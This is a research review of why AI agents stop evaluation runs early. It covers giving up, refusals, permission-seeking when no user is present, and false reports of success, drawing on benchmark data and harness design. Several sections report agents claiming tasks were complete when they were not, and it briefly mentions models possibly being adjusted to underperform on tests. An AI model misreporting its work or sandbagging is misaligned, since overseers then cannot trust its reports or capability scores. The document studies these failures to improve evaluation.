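# Task abandonment and permission-seeking in tests of AI agents

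## How an agent test works and how a run can end too soon

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a file editor, so that it can carry out tasks. AI companies, government institutes and independent researchers test agents to estimate how much work they can do without human help and how dangerous they could be, for instance in breaking into computer systems. In these tests, agents often stop before they have finished the task. Some give up, refuse, or report a success they have not achieved, and others ask for approval when nobody is there to give it. Evaluators usually record all of these as failures, the same result they record when an agent works to the end and cannot do the task.

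Agents can stop early in most of their attempts. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, allowed two models up to 2,000 responses per attempt on 41 hard security tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 stopped on its own before reaching that limit in 96.7% of its attempts, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro did so in 92.7%.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Evaluators surround it with software, the harness (or scaffold), which gives the model tools, passes messages, sets limits and ends the run. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and it goes like this:

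1. The harness sends the model a task message, along with general instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model writes a response. Usually the response includes a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command".
3. The harness carries out the call, normally inside a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from real systems.
4. The harness adds the tool's output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes its next response.

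Steps 2 to 4 then repeat. The transcript is the full log of instructions, model messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Kang and colleagues count each model response as one turn, as does *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for Inspect, the test software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, instead uses "turn" for everything between a user's request and the agent's final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls.

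Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives a small example. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and sees three failures. In the second, it reads two files, and in the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again. In the fourth, it responds only with text, reporting that the tests now pass.

That last message contains no tool call, which makes it a stop response. Under native stopping, the rule in Anthropic's software and in Codex, the first stop response ends the loop. This rule suits everyday use. As Bolin points out, the final message may be a question for the user, and the work continues once the user answers. An automated test has no user to answer, so the same message can end the attempt permanently.

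### What ends a run

A stop response is one of six things that can end a run.

- The agent submits an answer and the harness accepts it. In one set of AISI's cyber tests, agents could submit as many guesses as they liked, and the run ended when one was right.
- The agent makes a "finish" call. Inspect's standard agent has a submit tool for this purpose. By default it gets a single submission, right or wrong.
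- The agent gives a stop response and the harness applies native stopping. Inspect does not do this by default. It sends a nudge, an automatic message asking the agent to go on or to submit. AISI's *ReAct Agent*, another part of the manual, explains why: models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it.
- The run exhausts its budget, meaning the turns, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it may use. Inspect still scores such a run, nearly always as incorrect.
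- The conversation fills the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. Long runs get there because the harness sends the whole history back every turn. Inspect then ends the run unless the evaluator has told it to drop old messages or to replace them with a summary, a step known as compaction.
- Something crashes: the sandbox, the connection to the model, or the harness itself. According to AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect leaves crashed runs unscored by default, though evaluators can choose to score whatever the agent had reached.

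An agent's score depends a good deal on its token budget. AISI found that for about 8% of its cyber tasks, agents succeeded only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An agent that runs out of tokens gets the same score as one that gives up.

Providers also use misuse filters, which are separate from the model and can block a response regardless of what the model would have done. By default, Inspect does not treat a blocked response as an error. It continues the run and scores whatever the agent produced, so a blocked response can appear in the results as an ordinary wrong answer. A provider may disable the filters for approved evaluators, a configuration known as "safeguards off", but the model may still refuse on its own.

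### Four ways to stop early

Stops that come from the agent itself fall into four rough groups. Each example line below is invented but typical of its group.

An agent gives up when it abandons a task with budget left, usually because it has judged the task impossible or too hard. It might write, "I have tried several approaches and I don't think this file is recoverable, so I'll leave it there."

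In a false completion, the agent reports that the task is done when required work is still unfinished. For example, the agent writes, "The update is finished and all tests pass," but the transcript shows that it never ran two of the tests.

Permission-seeking is halting to ask for confirmation, approval or more information: "I have found the faulty setting. Shall I go ahead and change it?"

Refusal comes in two forms. In a hard refusal, the model openly declines the task or a step of it: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with writing an exploit." (An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system.) In a soft refusal, the model just stops working on the task, for example by writing instructions for the user to follow.

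These groups overlap, and evaluators define them differently. AISI has counted claims that a task is impossible and requests for help as soft refusals, which covers much of what others would call giving up or permission-seeking. METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, sorts early stops more by their likely cause. In its guidelines, METR attributes waiting for approval to the model wrongly assuming that it is an assistant with a human available. It classes giving up with tokens left as poor judgement about how to use the budget.

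A harness with native stopping doesn't distinguish between these cases because it checks only whether the response contains a tool call. In a false completion, an agent that mistakenly treats the task as finished will often make the finish call, so even a harness with nudges won't send one.

### How evaluators turn runs into scores

Many cybersecurity tests use capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must obtain a hidden string of text called the flag. Scoring is easy because the harness only has to compare two strings, but a match does not guarantee that the agent used the intended skill. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models and separated real exploitation from shortcuts that flag-matching also counts as solved. An evaluator may therefore need the transcript to interpret a success as well as a failure.

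All-or-nothing scoring also gives no credit to agents that stop partway. ExploitBench, the benchmark that Kang and colleagues used, instead checks for 16 separate capabilities on each task, from reaching the flawed code to fully controlling the program, and the agent keeps credit for each one it demonstrates. Stopping early lowers the score but doesn't necessarily reduce it to zero.

Because agents behave differently from one run to the next, evaluators repeat each task. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k runs. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 20% and k = 10, this is about 89%. Repetition therefore makes up for early stops that happen in only some runs, but it doesn't help an agent that quits at the same obstacle every time.

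METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to the agent's results. The horizon does not measure how long the agent can run. METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. AISI uses the same idea for cyber tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

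### Could not, or did not

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), Romero, Li and colleagues define capability as what a model can do and propensity as what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give a slightly more precise definition of capability in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026): a model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. The difficult part is "when it tried", because an agent that stops at turn 4 of 100 has hardly met that condition.

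The two also behave differently as quantities. More capability never hurts, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong for a task. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, write the chance of success as proportional to

$$\sigma(a(\theta - b_l)) \times \sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls off outside that range, and σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. As θ increases, the product rises and then falls. The experiments covered risk aversion and three other tendencies but not persistence, though success plausibly depends on persistence in the same way. An agent with too little persistence drops approaches that would have worked, and one with too much spends its budget on an approach that won't work.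 METR lists both among the failures it expects to see.

An agent's test score depends on both its capability and its propensity to keep working. Suppose an agent keeps working in a fraction s of its runs, succeeds in a fraction c of those, and scores zero whenever it stops early. Its success rate is then s × c. A rate of 20% could come from an agent that always persists and succeeds one time in five (s = 1, c = 0.2), or from one that persists in a quarter of its runs and succeeds in 80% of those (s = 0.25, c = 0.8). An evaluator cannot simply divide the success rate by s to recover the agent's ability, because agents may well quit more often on tasks they would have failed anyway, and the estimate would then be too high. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is evidence of capability, never a direct measurement, and that interpreting it requires a theory of what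 being capable means.

Evaluators respond with elicitation, the effort to get the best performance a model can give. They may change the instructions, improve the tools or train the model further. METR does this to assess risk, since someone could steal or modify a model, and a large public will try many ways of using it. An outside evaluator may also worry that a developer has adjusted the model to fail the test while keeping most of the ability. Much of the work is finding spurious failures, which do not reflect a real limit of ability and have an easy general fix. METR warns that evaluators will underestimate a model if they miss fixable failures, and overestimate it if they wrongly excuse real ones.

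In a hypothetical run, an agent has 100 turns to complete a beginner's capture-the-flag exercise, where the flag is inside an archive file in a folder. In turn 1 the agent lists the folder, in turn 2 it reads a note there, and in turn 3 it tries to open the archive and gets an error. In turn 4 it writes, "The archive is corrupted, so I can't recover the flag," and calls no tool. Under native stopping, that message ends the run with 96 turns unused and a score of zero.

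Suppose that the first four turns are the same, but the harness replies with the nudge "Please continue with the task." In turn 5 the agent searches the rest of the disk. In turn 6 it opens an intact backup copy, and in turn 7 it submits the flag and scores one. The nudge didn't mention backups, so the agent found the solution itself, although it did learn from the nudge that nobody had accepted its verdict. One such success shows that the model could do the task with a nudge, but not how often it would.

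If the disk had held no backup, the task would have been broken and the agent's message in turn 4 would have been correct, but the run would still have scored zero under native stopping.

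## Giving up and claiming success too soon

Agents also stop early in tasks unrelated to security. The most detailed recent figures come from *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), which tests agents on patient advocacy, the work of getting a patient the care that a doctor has recommended. It has 47 simulated cases built from real ones. In each case, the agent contacts simulated clinics, insurers and suppliers, finds out what each needs, and then places orders or files forms. It can take up to 150 actions, and it closes the case by calling a tool named "finish".

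### How often agents stop early

Fourteen models attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. In 1,053 of them, the agent did not achieve everything the case required. Agents ended 744 of these incomplete runs (71%) by calling "finish". Another 219 (21%) reached the action limit, and the remaining 90 ended in other ways. In 97% of the early finishes, the agent had already carried out at least one operation, such as placing an order.

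In one case, a woman's walker is beyond repair. The agent has instructions to keep working until a replacement reaches her home, and not to stop once it has found the equipment or started a request. All 14 models failed in all three attempts.

Models differ a lot in how their runs end. The table shows seven of the 14, each with 141 runs.

| Model | Average steps per run | Incomplete runs | Runs that used all 150 actions |
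|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 71 | 26 | 8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 90 | 48 | 23 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 96 | 67 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 46 | 87 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 122 | 28 |
| Inkling | 127 | 130 | 76 |

Some of the runs in the last column did meet all the requirements. A larger action budget might help Meta's Muse Spark or Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. It would probably do little for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which left about two thirds of its actions unused on average. More persistence doesn't guarantee a better score, though, since Inkling took the most steps and completed the fewest cases.

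A year earlier, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had suspected something similar in *The Tool Decathlon*. They gave agents 108 tasks in everyday and professional software, such as email, online shops and databases, with a limit of 100 turns, and sorted the tasks into three groups by the average number of turns models took. Success rates hardly differed between the medium and longest groups, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 even did better on the longest. Li and colleagues infer that length is not the only source of difficulty, and suggest as a possible explanation that models may be ending tasks before they have explored enough.

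They also single out Google's Gemini 2.5 models for giving up early. The turn counts support this only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 8 turns and succeeded in 4% of its runs. Every other model averaged at least 16 turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 26.5, more than the top-scoring Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but succeeded in only 10.5% of its runs.

The oldest counts come from METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Kwa, West and colleagues read the transcripts of 63 failed runs and gave each failure one label. The runs came from GPT-4 1106, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, and from o1, which OpenAI released a year later.

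| Type of failure | GPT-4 1106 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Premature abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Trying the same failed action again and again | 12 | 2 |
| Mistakes in logic or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Unworkable plan or unsuitable tools | 4 | 6 |
| Anything else | 1 | 1 |

Premature abandonment here means that the agent stops early and submits an answer that is either nonsensical or unchecked, so it covers both giving up and false completion. Its share of failures rose from a quarter to a half, but this doesn't show that o1 was more inclined to quit. As METR points out, o1 succeeded at more tasks, so the ones it failed were harder. The two models also ran in different harnesses. And because each failure got only one label, a model that no longer repeats failed actions will have a larger share of its failures under other labels.

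METR's 50% and BABA-Bench's 71% also count failures differently, so they don't show a trend. METR labelled each failure by its main cause, so a run that ended early after a reasoning error could count under reasoning. The BABA-Bench figure covers every incomplete run in which the agent called "finish", whatever had gone wrong before.

### False reports of success

Vasudevan and colleagues used the summary that the agent writes when it closes a case to judge whether it thought it had succeeded, because calling "finish" doesn't show this. Two reviewers labelled each summary without seeing the model, the case or the grade, and other reviewers settled their disagreements. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs with unmet requirements. Claude Opus 5 was right in 88% of the cases where it claimed completion, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

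The first two reviewers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They probably disagreed partly because about a third of the summaries reported some work as complete and some as open. The 32% excludes these mixed summaries, so stricter or looser reviewers would have arrived at a different percentage. The benchmark's software, not the reviewers, determined whether a run was incomplete.

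In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found an even wider spread between models. Advani analyzed 9,876 published runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, and sorted the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs by wording. For instance, a message that a refund "has been processed" counts as a claim of success. Human labels matched this sorting for 91.5% of the 200 messages checked.

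The agent falsely claimed success in 616 of the failed runs (36%) and admitted failure in 753 (44%). The rest were unclear. False claims made up 13% of failed runs for GPT-5.2, between 30% and 35% for two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, an Alibaba model trained to reason at length before answering.

Sometimes the harness produces a false ending, which an evaluator who reads only the last message would blame on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-examined Who&When, a collection of failed runs that researchers use to study agent errors. In 45% of the failures in the collection's hand-crafted part, the provider's content filter had crashed the run, and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

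### Why agents stop

An agent that wrongly judges its task complete has no reason to continue. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs on software, computer-use and science tasks. Annotators judged each step by the information the agent had at that point. In about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Agents that did notice a mistake usually did so after the environment returned an error message. When no error was visible, they noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

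A last step that looks correct doesn't prove that the agent believed it had succeeded. Reasoning text gives more evidence of what the agent believed, at least for one model. Advani read the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking in runs that ended with a false claim of success. The model tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

In 72% of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the transcript contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all the failed runs.

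Advani also studied AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, using runs by older models such as GPT-4o. In 1,879 failed runs, the agent explicitly reported success or failure, and 76% of these reports claimed success. Agents that falsely claimed success had typically looked things up but changed nothing. False claims were most common on the easiest tasks, where they made up 88% of the reports in failed runs, compared with 70% on the hardest. On the easy tasks, agents made these claims after 23 calls on average, while agents that admitted failure did so after 37. At least on easy tasks, then, agents seem to have stopped more because they rushed than because they had run out of things to try.

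Anthropic's engineers ran into the same problem with long coding projects. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the agent to engineers who work in shifts, with no memory of the previous shift. According to an outside summary of the post, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, this leads later sessions to see that much of the work exists and declare the whole project finished, and it leads agents to mark features as complete without testing them from end to end. Asking the agent to grade its own work may not solve this. According to *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of another Anthropic post, agents are overconfident about their own output, especially in matters of taste such as design.

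If missing checks are a cause, false claims should be rarer where somebody else can check. The customer-service runs offer some support for this. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the records, and false claims made up almost half of the failures. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also see and change the state of the system, and false claims made up 3% of the failures. Agents admitted failure in 79% of the failed telecom runs. But telecom is a single domain with 15 false claims, and it differs from the other two in more than the customer's role, so Advani treats the link as a hypothesis.

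Other agents stop because they judge the task impossible. In cyber tests, their verdict is "not exploitable". It is hard to say how often this happens. The closest figure is the 753 customer-service runs in which the agent admitted failure, but these include runs where it handed off to a human or asked a question such as whether to proceed. In BABA-Bench, any such verdict would have been wrong, because the researchers had verified that every case had a safe way to achieve all of its required outcomes.

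Approaching the context limit is a better-documented cause, at least for one model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as it neared the end of its context window, a behaviour some call "context anxiety". Engineers responded with context resets, in which the harness hands the work to a fresh session. *From Code Writing to Continuous Development*, an outside account of Anthropic's work, says that the later Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer needed the resets and could rely on automatic summaries of earlier work.

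This worry probably explains few of the early finishes in BABA-Bench. The harness kept only the eight latest exchanges word for word, along with a file of established facts, so the context window was less likely to fill up. It also showed the agent how many actions remained, and Gemini 3.7 Flash typically stopped with around 100 left.

Training may also favour confident endings. If a developer rewards an agent according to another model's judgement of its runs, and that judge takes confident language as a sign of success, the agent will learn to end confidently whether or not it has succeeded. Three of the models Advani tested as judges rated confident closing messages as more complete than admissions of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the real outcome. The best of the five judges scored 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1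 is perfect. Giving judges the full task specification didn't help much.

This evidence about judges doesn't show that any developer trained a model in this way. The harness can also produce confident endings. AppWorld's runs used four agent designs with the same four model families. Two of the designs reported success every time they finished a task, while the other two sometimes reported failure, a difference that training alone can't explain.

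### Do early stops hide ability?

Quitting can hide people's ability. Kwa and colleagues paid skilled professionals to attempt METR's tasks, and the pay scheme gave them a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to the next task. METR calculated a time horizon for these people in the same way as for models and got about 1.5 hours, although it paid them for up to 8 hours per task. METR considers the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

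Vasudevan and colleagues favour the opposite reading for agents. They argue that agents mainly fail to work out the steps needed to reach the goal. On this view, an agent that stops early calls "finish" because it doesn't know what else to do. To test this, they gave Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 a verified list of steps for each case. The share of runs that achieved everything required rose from 38% to 97% for Gemini and from 53% to 98% for Muse Spark. The share that also followed every procedural rule, such as getting the patient's consent, rose from 30% to 92% for Gemini and from 44% to 97% for Muse Spark.

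Two other results fit the researchers' interpretation. Across all 14 models, 834 incomplete runs ended before the action limit, and in 688 of these the agent had not yet found all the required information. Obstacles such as delays, deadlines and false leads don't seem to have caused agents to quit. When the researchers removed these obstacles, Gemini's completion rate fell by 8 percentage points and Muse Spark's rose by only 2.

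However, the experiment with the verified route doesn't distinguish an agent that could not find the next step from one that did not look for it. The list of steps shows the agent both how to proceed and how much work is left, so an agent that would otherwise have declared the case finished can see that it isn't. A list of the required outcomes, without the steps, would help to separate these two kinds of agent.

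Repeated attempts give a rough idea of how often a model failed a case it was able to complete. Of the 1,053 incomplete runs, 288 (27%) were attempts at a case that the same model completed in at least one of its other two attempts. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, which never reached the action limit, the figure is 18 of 87 (21%). The other 765 incomplete runs were attempts at cases that the model never completed. The simplest explanation is that the model couldn't complete them, although an agent that always quits at the same obstacle would produce the same pattern.

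Studies that trace failures back to their origin also suggest that agents fail because they are unable to do the task. Rahman and colleagues classified 6,967 mistakes and found that only 2.7% concerned how the agent ended the task, for example by giving up or declaring success too early. Another 2.6% concerned testing and checking. The first mistake in a run was most often in reasoning or planning (46%). However, a run can contain many mistakes but ends only once, so mistakes in ending the task could affect much more than 2.7% of runs.

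Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* that planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks required more steps. But none of their seven failure categories is for stopping early, so an agent that quit with a workable plan would have fallen under another category.

Another test is to stop agents from finishing too soon and count how many then succeed. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, did this with small artificial tasks, such as looking up or adding up figures. The agent could declare a task complete only if software could trace every part of its answer to a tool result and recompute it. Liu compared this rule with a harness in which another model could approve the agent's decision to stop.

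In 66 runs that started from a half-finished state, the agent ended too soon 40 times under the comparison harness and never under the stricter rule. Yet successful completions rose only from 92 to 97 out of 132 runs, which included 66 where the agent already had all the evidence. Most of the agents that could no longer stop early still didn't finish the task, but 17 of the 18 that recovered the missing evidence succeeded. The limit of four decisions and three further tool calls was very tight, so some agents that were able to finish may have run out of steps. Such a test would need to allow far more steps after the first stop to show what agents can do.

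## Asking for confirmation when no one is there to answer

Permission-seeking makes sense in a chat. Developers train chat assistants for conversations in which a person reads each message and usually answers, so asking a short question takes little time and may prevent a wrong guess. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company trains its Claude models to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. By default, its coding agent, Claude Code, also requires the user to approve each action. A model with this training may behave the same way in a test, where it has no indication that nobody will answer.

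Under native stopping, a question to the user ends the run. A nudge such as "Please continue" keeps the run going, and an agent that asked for permission can take it as approval. If the agent asked which of two files the user meant, the nudge doesn't answer the question, so the agent has to guess, look for the answer elsewhere or ask again. An agent that keeps asking eventually exhausts its budget.

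### What agents ask for

Agents stop and ask questions to get missing information, get approval for a risky step, or hand unfinished work back to the user.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates requests for information, such as which of two reports to send, from requests for approval, such as whether the agent may permanently delete a file, where the agent already has the facts it needs. In one experiment, agents carried out 48 small office and coding tasks with simulated tools, and whenever an agent ended with a question, the harness replied with the same approval. Of 227 such questions, 120 were simple requests for permission, and the agent then went ahead in 117 cases. Agents went ahead less often after the other 107 questions, in 33% of cases where the question concerned timing, 65% where it offered an alternative and 75% where it mixed a request for permission with one for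 information.

Requests for approval depend on risk, at least when models only have to judge an action. Pochampally showed ten models pairs of scenarios that differed in one feature, for example whether a file was moved to the trash or permanently deleted. When the action was irreversible, the share of trials in which a model chose to act fell by 17 to 63 percentage points. But every model asked less often when it had to do the task itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tool-using runs with a question. The two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

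An agent may hand work back even when it needs no further information or permission. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) followed a person and coding agents as they sped up kernels, small programs that do the heavy computation in AI systems. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked the person 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current state or stop. Every large improvement came after the person asked a question that sent the agent to a different part of the system or rejected a limit it had claimed, and none came after the person supplied missing information. This is one project, but it suggests that an agent can be giving up when it asks whether to stop.

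### How tests treat a question

| Test design | What happens when the agent asks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| No user | Nobody replies, and native stopping ends the run | The required final result |
| Automatic reply | The harness sends a fixed message, whatever the question | The required final result |
| Simulated user | Another model answers from the complete task description | The required final result, sometimes with a separate score for the questions |
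| Scored option to ask or hand over | The harness or a judge assesses the decision to ask | Asking when it was necessary, often alongside the final result |

In a test with no user, guessing usually scores at least as well as asking. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the example of AgentBench, a benchmark that includes database tasks and compares the final table with a correct one. An agent that guesses a record number correctly gets the same score as one that checked it first. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, an agent that uses extra steps to check may also reach the step limit.

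An automatic reply can be just as unhelpful. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely cited test of tool use, includes 800 scripted conversations in which the user's lines arrive in a fixed order. In half of them, a necessary value or tool is missing at one point, and the benchmark's own definition says the agent should ask for it. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the scoring software does not score the agent's response at this point. The next line of the script supplies the missing item whether or not the agent asked. If the agent then asks again, for instance to confirm a purchase, it gets no answer and fails the whole conversation because it did not call the expected tool.

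A simulated user can answer an agent's questions, but its designers have to decide how much it knows. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user that had the full description of a software problem and the locations of the files to change. It answered only from this material and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information. The researchers acknowledge that such a user may be more cooperative than a real one.

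Other tests score the decision to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave agents a tool for asking a human, with a language model behind it. The tool returns a missing detail only if the question targets one, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The agent's score for asking combines precision P, the share of its questions that were relevant, with recall R, the share of missing details it obtained:

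$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An agent that obtains 80% of the details by asking 50 questions, 8% of which are relevant, scores 14.5%, so agents cannot earn a high score by asking about everything.

Such scoring is difficult because someone has to decide when asking was right. *MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026), a customer-service test, uses a judge model to assess whether the agent needed to pass a customer to a human. *AgentAbstain* (2026) instead pairs tasks so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. Three annotators each approved at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs, though all three agreed on only 89%. People disagreed more about Pochampally's scenarios. Three annotators chose between acting, asking permission, requesting information and refusing, and were unanimous on 79 of the 156.

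### Experiments with incomplete tasks

Answers help agents a great deal when a task lacks information they need. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took 500 real reports of software problems and had GPT-4o write a shorter, much less detailed version of each. Agents worked from the full report, the short version alone, or the short version with a simulated user whom they had to question. All six models solved significantly more problems with the user than with the short version alone. With the user's help, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with the full report, while the older Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

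In another experiment, each agent received either a full or a short report and a note that it could ask if anything was unclear. Within its first three turns, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 56% of the short reports and 8% of the full ones. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked on 3% of the short reports, and Qwen 3 Coder on almost none. Stronger encouragement raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate on short reports to 82%, with fewer needless questions, but it also led Llama 3.1 to ask on more than 90% of the reports, whether or not they were complete. So chat training doesn't make every model ask too much, since some hardly ask at all.

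Trinh and colleagues tested newer models on 300 database and software tasks. Annotators had removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. The table shows the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts, first with all the details and then with only the option to ask for them. The "details obtained" columns show how many of the missing details the model got by asking.

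| Model | Database: all details given | Database: option to ask | Database: details obtained | Software: all details given | Software: option to ask | Software: details obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
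| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The drop in success makes agents seem worse at asking than they are, because an agent needs every missing detail to solve a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of getting each of four missing details would get all four in about 14% of its attempts.

Agents often can't see what is missing until they start work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not explore the database, the share of missing details it obtained fell from 61% to 11%. Agents can also recognise that they are stuck and still not ask. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Training can improve how agents ask. After the researchers rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions, it asked better questions and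 solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent first questioned a simulated client, with no time limit, then wrote the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna's software passed every test in 6% of tasks with no client, 49% after questioning the client, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The instructions told agents to ask about essentials, such as the software's inputs and outputs. Without such details, even good software could fail the tests, which probably explains part of the gain.

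A correct answer can also come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) inserted missing information at fixed points in a run, whether or not the agent had asked for it. They used tasks from *LHAW* (2026), which removes details from long tasks that agents can otherwise make real progress on. On one set of tool-use tasks with unclear goals, agents solved 40% of the tasks at least once in three attempts without the information. They solved 78% when they received it 10% of the way through the run and 50% when they received it 30% of the way through. By 70%, the information made no difference. Missing inputs, such as which data source to use, did less damage, and agents could still benefit from learning them about halfway through.

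The same researchers then let three models decide when to ask, over 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude, too late to help much when the goal itself was unclear. Even a helpful reply can therefore do less once an agent has stopped, because the agent may already have done much of its work on a wrong assumption.

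Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as agents asked more. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Exploring the code first may also help agents ask fewer questions. In the *Ambig-SWE* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 did this and learned nearly as much from about four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

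### Asking in real use

Anthropic and a group at Stanford have both measured how often Claude Code stops to ask, and their results conflict. An "exchange" here means everything from a user's message until the agent next stops, rather than a single model response.

Anthropic analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted about 5% of exchanges and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also turned on full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users.

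*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions with various coding agents, collected from developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask in only about 3% of exchanges, while users interrupted it in about 4.5%. Users objected to the agent's work, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure, after about 46% of exchanges.

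Baumann and colleagues point out the conflict but don't resolve it. The developers they studied work on open-source projects and chose to share their logs, so they may give Claude Code different work from most users. The two research groups may also have defined a question differently. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of sessions, it is safer to treat the 3% figure as the rate for one community than for Claude Code in general.

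Anthropic also used Claude to sort the reasons for stopping. The most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%) and asking for missing passwords or access (12%). Requests for approval or confirmation made up 11% of stops. That figure may be low partly because users already approve actions through Claude Code's permission prompts. If stops in tests have a similar mix, a fixed "yes" would answer only a small share of them.

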